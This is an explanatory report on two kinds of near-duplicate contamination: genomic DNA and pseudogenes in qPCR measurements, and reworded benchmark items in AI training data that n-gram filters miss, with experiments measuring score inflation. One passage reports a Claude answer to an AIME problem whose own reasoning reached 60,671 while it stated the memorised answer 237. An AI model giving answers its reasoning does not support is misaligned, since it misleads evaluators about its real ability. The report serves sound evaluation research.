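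Let G be the number of DNA templates in each tube and T the total number of templates, including cDNA, in the tube with the enzyme. Both tubes contain the same amount of product when they cross the threshold. If each cycle doubles the copies, then

G × 2^(Cq without RT) = T × 2^(Cq with RT),

and the genomic share of the signal is

G/T = 2^−(Cq without RT − Cq with RT).

A gap of three cycles thus means that 12.5% of the signal came from genomic DNA. If the efficiency E is below 1, the base of the power is 1 + E instead of 2, which makes the share somewhat larger:

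| Gap in cycles | Genomic share with perfect doubling | Genomic share at 90% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Ngay Lukusa, Van Reet and colleagues (2021), in *Trypanosome SL-RNA detection in blood and cerebrospinal fluid*, used this formula in a test for sleeping sickness. The test detects the parasite's RNA, because only live parasites make it, whereas their DNA can persist long after a cure. Of 92 positive blood samples, 30 gave no signal without the enzyme and 61 had a genomic share below 4%. The remaining sample had a share of 39%, which corresponds to a gap of less than one and a half cycles.

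DNase reduces DNA contamination but does not always eliminate it. Maravi, Castaneda-Carpio and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of reference genes for RT-qPCR relative expression analysis*, still detected DNA in treated RNA from tapeworms. The tubes without reverse transcriptase crossed the threshold 7 to 14 cycles later than those with it, so DNA contributed less than 1% of the signal. The same traces can matter much more when the RNA being measured is scarce. *Transcriptome Analysis of Hepatitis C Virus-Infected Hepatoma Cells* describes how leftover DNA increasingly interfered with measurements of two rare RNAs until the laboratory added three further purification steps.

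According to Drude and colleagues, laboratories usually accept a genomic share below 3%, a limit they call arbitrary. This corresponds to a gap of about five cycles. The same preparation can meet the limit for one gene and fail it for another with scarcer RNA or more pseudogenes.

The control without RT cannot detect a pseudogene that the cells transcribe. Suppose a tube contains 1,000 cDNA templates from the gene, 1,000 from its pseudogene's RNA and 10 pieces of genomic DNA. The control contains only the 10 pieces of DNA and crosses the threshold 7.7 cycles later. The formula gives a genomic share of 0.5%, well within the usual limit, but the reading is twice what it should be. In the Oct4 case, the entire signal could have come from pseudogene RNA and the control would still have looked excellent.

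### Subtracting the genomic signal

A laboratory that measures many genes needs many tubes without RT, one for each combination of sample and gene. *Correction of RT-qPCR data for genomic DNA-derived signals with ValidPrime* proposes a cheaper method that corrects the reading as well as detecting a problem. It adds a pair of primers for a stretch of DNA that cells do not transcribe, so any signal from these primers must come from genomic DNA, even in a tube that also contains cDNA.

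The laboratory also runs both the additional primers and the gene's primers on a reference sample of pure genomic DNA, because some primers copy more from the genome than others. Suppose that in the reference sample the additional primers cross the threshold at cycle 25 and the gene's primers cross at cycle 23, perhaps because they fit several pseudogenes. In the experimental sample, the additional primers cross at cycle 33, eight cycles later than in the reference. With genomic DNA alone, the gene's primers should also cross eight cycles later, at cycle 31. If they cross at cycle 29, two cycles earlier than that, genomic DNA accounts for a quarter of the signal. Subtracting it leaves three quarters, which corresponds to a corrected Cq of 29.4.

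For 40 samples and 10 genes, controls without RT would take 400 reactions. ValidPrime would take 51: one for each sample, one for each gene and one for the additional primers on the reference DNA. ValidPrime's correction remained accurate even when genomic DNA contributed about 60% of the signal. *Gene expression profiling in pbMEC*, a study of cells from cows' udders, used ValidPrime instead of controls without RT while measuring dozens of genes at once.

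Because the calibration uses the whole genome, ValidPrime accounts for genomic copies of pseudogenes even if the laboratory doesn't know how many there are. It cannot correct for cDNA from transcribed pseudogenes. The additional primers don't detect this cDNA, so the calculation counts it as part of the RNA signal.

### Identifying the product

To detect a transcribed pseudogene, a laboratory has to identify what the primers copied. Many laboratories use a melting curve, in which the instrument slowly heats the product and records the temperature at which its strands separate and the fluorescence drops. This temperature depends on the product's length and sequence, so two peaks usually indicate two products. But as Bustin and colleagues point out, a single peak at the right temperature does not prove that the product is correct, because different products can melt at the same temperature.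 A pseudogene is especially likely to pass this test because it may differ from the gene by only a few bases. A gel shows only the product's length, which was correct in all the misleading Oct4 results.

Sequencing can distinguish a gene from its pseudogene if they differ somewhere between the primers. The ends of the product don't help, because they carry the primers' own sequence. Redshaw and Strain's product was long and had about 14 differences from Oct4. Quantitative PCR typically uses products of 50 to 200 bases. At the same rate of difference, a stretch of 100 bases would contain only about two differences, and some stretches would contain none.

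Sequencing the whole PCR product at once can mask a rare sequence behind a more common one. To avoid this, a laboratory can separate individual product molecules and sequence them one by one. If 15 of 20 molecules come from the pseudogene, and both templates amplify equally well, about a quarter of the measured amount comes from the gene. A small sample can still miss a rare sequence. If the gene made up 5% of the product, a sample of 20 molecules would include no copy of it 36% of the time.

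### Independent assays and functional tests

A second measurement helps only if the same pseudogenes are unlikely to affect it. Redshaw and Strain's two pairs of Oct4 primers agreed because both copied pseudogenes. It is better to place the second pair, or at least one of its primers, where the gene has a base that none of the pseudogenes share. Redshaw and Strain cite a study by Liedtke and colleagues that did this and found no Oct4 activity in cells from human cord blood or adult blood. A fluorescent probe that binds between the primers, at such a base, can also reduce the false signal.

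Antibodies avoid the problem of shared DNA sequences because they detect protein, which most pseudogenes do not produce. But they can bind to the wrong protein, as they did in the mice without Oct4. The same test would work for PCR, because any signal that remains after the laboratory has deleted the gene from all the cells cannot come from that gene.

A promoter test like Redshaw and Strain's does not measure the gene's RNA, so pseudogenes cannot affect it. It shows whether a cell can activate the promoter, but not how much RNA the gene makes. This makes it suitable for a dispute about whether a gene is on or off, as with Oct4, but it cannot correct a reading that is, say, 40% too high.

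### Pseudogenes that pass for new species

In wildlife surveys, a pseudogene can add a species that does not exist. Biologists often identify insects by a standard 658-base stretch of COI, a gene in the separate DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. They compare this "barcode" with a library and usually treat sequences that differ by more than 2% as separate species. But pieces of mitochondrial DNA, called NUMTs, have also ended up in the chromosomes in the cell nucleus. The barcode primers may copy both the real COI gene and its NUMTs, and a NUMT that has changed enough looks like a second species.

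In *Interrogating 1000 insect genomes for NUMTs*, Hebert, Bock and Prosser (2023) searched the genomes of 1,002 insect species for such copies. They found 8,423 copies at least 100 bases long in the 668 species with the best data. About two thirds had a defect that would reveal them as pseudogenes: a misplaced stop signal, or a gain or loss of bases that disrupts the protein code. The other 2,816 had neither, so a filter that looks for these defects would miss them. On average, these undamaged copies differed from the real gene by 10.1%, far more than the 2% that separates species.

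The risk is higher for shorter products. Only 226 undamaged copies both spanned the whole barcode and differed from the real gene by more than 2%. Some were nearly identical to each other, so they would add 139 apparent species to the 632 that the real genes gave, an increase of 22%. With products of 300 bases the increase would be 58%, and with 150 bases it would be 111%. Short products fit inside many more of the copies, and short copies are also less likely to contain a defect. Researchers cannot always choose longer products, because DNA from old museum specimens, water or soil has often broken into short pieces.

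These percentages assume that a survey picks up every copy, which is unlikely. Hebert and colleagues estimate that mitochondrial copies of COI outnumber each nuclear copy by about 150 to 1 in DNA from a whole insect. To catch up within 35 cycles, a nuclear copy would have to grow about 15% faster per cycle, a much larger advantage than the 2% to 5% in Polz and Cavanaugh's experiments. But a survey that sequences thousands of molecules from one sample may count a nuclear copy as a rare species even if it never catches up.

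How well the filter works also depends on the gene. Some surveys use mitochondrial genes for ribosomal RNA, which do not code for proteins and so have no stop signals or protein code to check. Hebert and colleagues estimate that using these genes roughly triples the exposure to undetected copies. They recommend using the longest possible products and keeping a library of known nuclear copies, so that researchers can recognise the copies even when they have no defects.

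### How often papers report these controls

Drude and colleagues examined over 400 papers that used quantitative PCR to measure gene activity, published in leading genetics and plant science journals in September and October 2021. About nine in ten gave their primer sequences, so a reader could at least search for matching pseudogenes. Only 8% of the genetics papers and 13% of the plant science papers reported checking what the primers amplified. These figures include papers that only stated that this was done, and a gel or melting curve counted as a check. Drude and colleagues found no evidence that any of the papers used controls without reverse transcriptase.

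Some of the laboratories probably ran controls they did not report. Drude and colleagues also did not follow references to methods described in other papers, or check whether the primers lay in different exons. The survey therefore shows how seldom readers can rule out a pseudogene, but it does not measure how many results are wrong.

Reporting has not improved since then on the points compared in *Real-Time Reverse Transcription Quantitative PCR (RT-qPCR) Methodological Standards and Reporting Practices* (Bustin and Wittwer, 2025), which scored 85 randomly chosen papers from 2019 and 85 from 2024. The share reporting amplification efficiency fell from 13% to 1%, and the share reporting whether the RNA was intact fell from 22% to 11%. Among recent papers that cited the MIQE guidelines, 40% reported efficiency and 31% reported RNA quality. The guidelines may have helped, but careful laboratories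 may also be more likely to cite them.

The guidelines have never put much emphasis on pseudogenes. The original *MIQE checklist* from 2009 classed a database search of the primers as essential, but information about pseudogenes and readings without RT only as desirable. The 2009 guidelines had more than 17,000 citations by May 2025, according to *MIQE 2.0 and the Urgent Need to Rethink qPCR Standards* (Bustin, 2025). The 2025 revision calls controls without RT indispensable in its main text, but a note to its checklist makes them desirable but not essential once a laboratory has shown that the sample is free of DNA. The text also advises laboratories to consider pseudogenes when they design primers, but the checklist has no entry for them, so an author can complete it without saying whether the gene has pseudogenes.

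## How do near-duplicates get past the filters on training data?

Before ordering primers, a laboratory can search the genome for other sequences the primers would match. AI developers do something similar in decontamination, when they search their training data for text that matches benchmarks and delete it. Most published methods compare wording, so they can find exact duplicates but miss many reworded ones.

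### Where near-duplicates come from

Some near-duplicates come from the benchmark itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists three routes into the training data: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data that developers build from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions.

Other near-duplicates come from the same sources as the benchmark. MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in the training data for a 2026 model. Most came from textbooks, homework-help sites and crawled documents that repackage the same material.

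Online discussions also produce near-duplicates, for instance when a forum user explains the solution to a contest problem without repeating the question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists discussions and solution fragments among the material that can survive exact deduplication, but does not measure how common they are.

Developers also create near-duplicates unintentionally. A language model that writes practice problems may produce some that resemble test items. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports rephrased versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises generated by GPT-3.5. Machine translation can turn one leaked test item into many. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus translated across 36 languages,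 where a test item in the English source would reappear in each translation. The team filtered the English text for its own training experiment, but did not filter the corpus it released.

### What the standard filters compare

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or word fragments. The developer collects every n-gram in the benchmark, scans the training data for them, and removes the documents that match. According to Yang and colleagues, the GPT-3 paper counted a shared 13-gram as contamination, and the GPT-4 report counted a shared run of 50 characters.

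Another method measures how much two whole texts have in common. If A and B are their sets of n-grams, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of n-grams in both texts divided by the number in either. Computing this for every pair of documents would take too long, so developers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function gives each n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals J. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the share of matches estimates J. A typical filter removes texts with an estimate of at least 0.8.

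Take the earlier benchmark item, "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" It has 15 words and therefore three 13-grams, which start at the first, second and third words. Here is how three near-duplicates compare with it, using two-word sequences for the Jaccard similarity:

| Training example | Shared 13-grams | Longest shared run of characters | Jaccard similarity |
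|---|---|---|---|
| "bus" instead of "train" | 1 | 70 | 0.75 |
| "trip" instead of "journey" | 0 | 39 | 0.75 |
| Maria's roast | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first two examples each change one word. The 13-gram and 50-character rules catch the "bus" version because a change near the start leaves a long run intact. They miss the "trip" version because the change is in the middle, where every 13-gram includes it. A Jaccard threshold of 0.8 misses both. The roast question shares no two consecutive words with the item, so even a 2-gram filter would miss it.

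Jaccard similarity also works poorly when a long page contains a short item. If a 1,000-word page contained the train question word for word, their similarity would be only about 0.014. MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity, is better suited to finding two nearly identical documents.

### When different questions match

Shorter n-grams catch more rewording, but they also flag unrelated text. Yang and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two algebra questions each ask which of two statements are true. The statements differ, but the four options, from "True, True" to "False, True", are the same. With their letters, the options contain 12 words and 59 characters. That is one word too few to trigger the 13-gram rule, but enough to trigger an 8-gram rule or, if the filter keeps spaces and punctuation, the 50-character rule.

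Background passages cause similar errors. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a 13-gram check of samples from four training corpora against 12 benchmarks. For nine of them, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any sample. The other three matched more often because of shared passages, not leaked answers.

Newer filters are designed to reduce these false alarms. *K2-Horizon* describes one that searches for 8-grams, gives rare ones more weight than common ones, and requires a closer match for short items. The filter in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, also weights the overlap with an item's question, answer and passage, and flags a text when the score reaches 0.8. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), about a model for formal mathematics, describes a stricter rule. For problems in ordinary language, the complete statement must match and contain at least 12 content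 tokens (words or word fragments).

These refinements do not help with reworded items. *K2-Horizon* reports a scan of its data against 208 benchmarks, in which the highest contamination rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. But it also states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items, so the low rate is weak evidence that the data contains few near-duplicates.

### Filters that compare meaning

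Yang and colleagues showed early on how easily reworded test items pass contamination filters. They had a language model such as GPT-4 rewrite each item, ran a filter on the result, and tried again if the filter caught it. In one arithmetic problem, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rewritten problem passed a 10-gram filter. They also translated Python problems into other programming languages. Models trained on the rewritten items scored much higher on the originals. Because the procedure rejects any version that the filter catches, it shows that near-duplicates can pass but not how often they do so in ordinary training data.

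An embedding model offers a way to look past the wording. It converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

The similarity threshold is hard to set. Yang and colleagues found that a reworded question about US history was hard to distinguish from other questions on the same subject. A low threshold would flag them all, while a high one would miss the duplicate. Embedding models not trained on several languages also tend to miss translations.

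They therefore used embeddings only to find the training examples closest to each test item, and then asked a strong language model whether the two were the same problem in each pair. In samples of two public training corpora, RedPajama and StarCoder-Data, this search found duplicates of 8% to 18% of the HumanEval problems.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a larger search of this kind on Olmo 3's published training data. They embedded all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They compared this data with four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (identifying the culprit in murder mysteries), and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

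For MBPP and CodeForces, they took up to 100 close matches per item from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, classified each pair as a duplicate or not, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs it flagged. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. MBPP items typically had tens of duplicates, while CodeForces problems had only a few. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

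The results also show why a similarity threshold is not enough. Almost no pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were.

The search found no duplicates of MuSR, but at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items appeared word for word in the data for reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards correct answers. A 13-gram filter should catch exact copies of such long puzzles, so probably nobody had checked that dataset against ZebraLogic. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

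Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how many of the confirmed MBPP and CodeForces pairs the published filters would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
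| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. However, the Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed many of the duplicates that such filters can catch, so the filters might do better on unfiltered data.

### How accurate were the judges?

The figures for MBPP and CodeForces depend on the language models that judged the pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared the first judge's answers with their labels. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that had the same task. It was less accurate when the test item was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It mislabelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates.

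They conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds, since the judge missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported and the search covered only part of the data. But the headline figures count items with at least one duplicate, and with up to 500 pairs per item, even a low false-positive rate can inflate them. Suppose the two judges together wrongly accepted 0.3% of non-duplicates, with each error independent of the others. The chance of at least one false duplicate among 500 non-duplicate pairs would be 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. A sample of 190 pairs is too small to rule out such a low error rate.

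The closest matches give a more reliable estimate because they involve far fewer pairs. About 90% of MBPP items had a duplicate as their closest match. If this means the closest match in each of the five datasets, an error rate of 5.5% would produce a false duplicate for only about a quarter of items. For CodeForces, 28.4% of problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and an error rate of 0.3% would account for very few of those. The MBPP result therefore looks reliable, but the 75.9% for CodeForces could be too high or too low.

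### Leak or teaching material?

Even if the judges were right about every pair, it is debatable whether all the pairs should count as contamination. MBPP items are simple enough for a beginning programmer, such as writing a function to flatten a list, keep only the even numbers in a list, or calculate the volume of a sphere. The match for the sphere item was a short C++ function that someone could easily have written without seeing MBPP. Any corpus large enough to teach a model programming will contain such functions, and removing them all could make the model worse at routine work.

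Spiesberger and colleagues reply that they count an example as a duplicate if learning it is enough to solve the test item, regardless of where it came from. An independently written sphere function provides the answer as surely as a copy of the item does, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model can solve problems it has not seen.

They also consider the objection that developers may want to cover every common task in training. They accept this aim as valid, but argue that reports should then say openly that the training and test data are not separate. They add that covering known tasks very well may not amount to handling new ones.

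Whether a duplicate distorts the score therefore depends on the class of problems the benchmark represents. If that class is routine Python, most of its tasks probably have duplicates in the training data too. As long as the test items have no more duplicates than other routine tasks, the score can still be a fair estimate of *p*, the model's success rate on the class. The score will be too high if they have more, for instance because many websites reprint the benchmark. In either case, the score is misleading as a measure of skill on unfamiliar problems.

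CodeForces problems are harder, so it is less plausible that every corpus contains them. But only about 27% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs restate the same problem, whether word for word, in a paraphrase or in another language. In 63.2% of pairs, the problems are different but the same algorithm solves both. A model that has learned the algorithm from one problem must still recognise that it applies to the other, which is much of the difficulty in a programming contest.

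The second judge had to decide whether the training problem gives significant insight into "a major part" of the test problem. This standard is looser than the functional definition, although the judges' instructions excluded pairs that share only a common technique.

In one of the published MBPP pairs, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both, but only if the programmer thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, a step the training example does not include.

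### What laboratories report

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the decontamination methods described in nine model releases, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every named method compares text using n-grams of 10 to 20 words or tokens. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic method but gives no details. Newer releases either refer to older ones or do not discuss decontamination.

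The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic published with the model in November 2025, gives the fullest recent account of these filters. Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, so this filter misses a page that quotes only one. It also removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-grams with a benchmark, and any that contained a canary string, a distinctive code that benchmark authors insert so that developers can find and exclude their material.

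Reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, still got through the filters, along with official solutions and answers written by other models. This showed in one of Claude's answers, where its reasoning led to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave 237, the correct answer to the competition problem.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards acknowledge remaining problems with decontamination. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 calls the process "not an exact science". It reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025 but warns that contamination may have inflated it. By April, Anthropic had added a filter for Claude Mythos Preview that removes training examples with images matching those in a benchmark. The text of most question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, was still in the training data. Anthropic left out the model's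 MMMU-Pro score because it could not determine how much contamination had affected the result.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on decontamination. It reports a score of 91.33% on mathematics problems taken from research abstracts posted in June 2026, the last month the training data covers. Anthropic did not check whether the training data included those abstracts and says it cannot rule out contamination.

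The computing required does not by itself explain why developers rely on text matching. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their sample in about two days on eight H100 chips. Embedding the whole corpus would take roughly a hundred times as much computing, or 1,600 chip-days, which a company with 10,000 H100s could finish in about four hours.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small classifier for MBPP that found 89% of the duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the other pairs. They estimate that only about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. Applied to 10,000 examples, the classifier would flag three or four real duplicates and about 71 examples that aren't duplicates. The classifier would therefore need a first step that narrows down the candidates, as in the search of Olmo 3.

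Some developers instead limit what they claim for a benchmark. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report on a model for industrial purchasing, acknowledges that text matching cannot remove all paraphrases. Its developers also used the model's errors on their main benchmark, IndustryBench, to choose which training data to add. They therefore describe IndustryBench as a diagnostic tool for development rather than a strictly blind test.

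## How much do near-duplicates raise a benchmark score?

Filters leave many near-duplicates in training data, but counting them does not show how much they raise a score. A model may learn nothing lasting from a duplicate that appears only once among billions of documents. It may also learn something from one duplicate that helps it answer other test items. To measure the effect, researchers train a model with and without the duplicates and compare the scores.

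### A formula for the inflation

Suppose that a model would answer a share *p* of a benchmark's items correctly without contamination, and that its training data contains duplicates of a share *c* of the items. On these seen items its accuracy is *q*. Training on the duplicates may also change its accuracy on the unseen items, by an amount *g*. The observed score is then

S = *p* + *c*(*q* − *p*) + (1 − *c*)*g*,

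and the inflation is S − *p*. The formula assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard.

An experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues on MuSR, the murder-mystery benchmark, supplies a figure for every term. The model solved 66.0% of the mysteries before the experiment. After training on rewritten versions of half of them, it solved 85.8% of the seen mysteries and 86.2% of the unseen ones. So *p* = 66.0, *q* = 85.8, *g* = 20.2 and *c* = 0.5, which gives

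S = 66.0 + 0.5 × 19.8 + 0.5 × 20.2 = 86.0.

Near-duplicates inflate the score by 20 points, and half of that comes from items that had no duplicates. A tester who only compared the trained model's scores on seen and unseen items would find a difference of less than half a point, and might conclude that contamination had no effect.

### Training on a whole reworded benchmark

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested the extreme case in which every item has a duplicate, so that *c* = 1 and the observed score is *q*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on reworded versions of entire test sets. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters rose from 45.3% to 88.5% on MMLU, and the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

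Translated duplicates also raised scores, though by less. CodeLlama 13B reached 48.2% on HumanEval's Python problems after training on solutions in C, and 67.1% after training on solutions in five other programming languages.

These results are closer to a maximum than to a typical effect. Yang and colleagues trained the models for 16 passes over the reworded MMLU questions, whereas ordinary training data has a few duplicates scattered through a huge amount of other text. They also had no unseen items and no control benchmark (a second test of the same skill), so their experiment cannot show whether the models learned anything beyond the items themselves.

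### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues added both. They split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items of both halves, with eight answers per item. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step solutions for the training examples because Olmo 3 Instruct does not normally reason at length before answering.

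The researchers created their own semantic duplicates. Each MuSR mystery has an underlying tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. A language model wrote a new story from the same tree, or from a version with changes that did not affect the solution. For ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, for example turning colours into shapes. For MBPP, Opus 4.5 reworded the tasks and wrote different Python programs to solve them.

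The control benchmarks were TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. The table shows score changes, in percentage points, relative to the model before fine-tuning. The whole-benchmark column shows the inflation calculated with the formula above.

| Duplicates used for training | Seen items | Unseen items | Whole benchmark | Control |
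|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | +21.6 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new story from the same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +20.0 | +1.0 |
| MuSR, facts about the innocent suspect also changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +21.7 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | +9.0 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic, shuffled, replaced and paraphrased | −8.9 | −8.5 | −8.7 | +0.3 |
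| MBPP, exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | +9.5 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, reworded | +8.7 | +7.2 | +8.0 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, training on the rewritten mysteries raised the score as much as training on exact copies. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely raised the score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too different from those in the test. The ZebraLogic baseline is also unreliable, because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark. Its score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning stage that contained those copies. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused that rise, but reinforcement learning on other problems may have contributed.

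Each MBPP accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of nearly 5. By that measure, the 16.6-point gain from exact duplicates is clearly real, but the 7.2-point gain on unseen items could be chance.

The score on HumanEval, the control for MBPP, rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on reworded duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of shallow generalization excludes gains that extend to a related benchmark. The HumanEval score may have risen because Opus 4.5 wrote several different programs for each task, with a comment above every line, which is good material for learning Python in general. If so, part of the MBPP gain reflects better programming, although the formula counts all of it as inflation.

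### Duplicates or practice?

Another group of models was trained on the texts in Olmo 3's data whose embeddings were closest to those of the benchmark items, excluding duplicates. Training on text about a similar topic was not enough to raise the scores substantially. MuSR accuracy went from 66.0% to 68.6% or 65.3%, depending on the dataset. MBPP rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

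But the closest matches for MuSR reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like a MuSR mystery among them. These models therefore had no practice on puzzles of the same kind, and such practice alone might have produced the gain.

The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the training data, so the gain on them must come from something that the MuSR mysteries have in common. The model may have learned to check each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, or simply how to lay out an answer. Accuracy was the same on both halves, so having a duplicate of the item itself added little or nothing. The unseen half may be slightly easier, as Opus 4.5 scored 92.8% on it and 90.4% on the other, but that would hide an advantage from duplicates of only two or three points. A direct test would be to train on newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test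 item.

Olmo 3 may also have learned from the way Opus 4.5 reasons. In a shorter run, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the rewritten mysteries with solutions from either Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini. Its MuSR score rose from 66.0% to 86.8% with Opus 4.5's solutions and to 82.4% with GPT-4.1 mini's, so using the stronger model explains about four points of the gain. However, GPT-4.1 mini itself scores 84.0% on MuSR, so the remaining 16 points may also come partly from imitating a more capable model.

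Training on a type of task can raise scores a great deal, even without any duplicates. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe practices such as adding questions and answers to pretraining data. For the same amount of compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

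They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which no longer had a significant lead.

Memorizing test items would not easily explain this pattern. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, in which the model rates each answer as a continuation of the text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same items as MMLU-style multiple-choice questions, the newer models outperformed the older ones. Since only the format had changed, the advantage came from familiarity with it.

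They call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The MuSR gain is similar. The trained model solves about 86% of new mysteries of that type, since the unseen half is a fair sample of them, but it may be no better at reasoning about stories in general.

TrueDetective should have shown whether the gain extended that far, but Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on it, where random guessing would give about 24%. A model that can hardly solve any of these puzzles may improve considerably at easier ones before its TrueDetective score changes. The flat result is therefore only weak evidence that the MuSR gain was shallow, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge.

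### A more realistic rate

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates exaggerates their share of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with their estimate for MBPP, four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. They took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training data and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. A clean version kept the original 10,000 examples, and a third contained 500 exact copies instead. They trained the base versions of three models, which had been through pretraining only, and passed over the data ten times. The table gives accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries:

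| Model | Before | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points compared with clean data, and the difference was statistically significant for all three models. On seen items the gain was 13 to 17 points. With half the items seen, the formula gives an inflation of 12 to 14 points for the whole benchmark.

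The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing. After five passes, the clean and contaminated versions were nearly level on unseen items, at 57.4% and 56.5%. The clean version then fell to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. The contaminated version finished only five points above the clean version's earlier 57.4%. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing because their clean versions improved during training and still finished well behind the contaminated ones.

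All three models started close to chance, which is 50% because each mystery has two suspects. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning how to approach such mysteries, which fresh examples might have taught equally well. A model that already handles the format should gain less.

The rate is also uncertain. The data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the real rate for this benchmark was zero. The estimated rate comes from MBPP, whose items have far more duplicates than CodeForces problems do. Even for MBPP the estimate seems high. If each of the 257 test items had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, about one training example in ten would duplicate some MBPP item, unless single examples often duplicate several.

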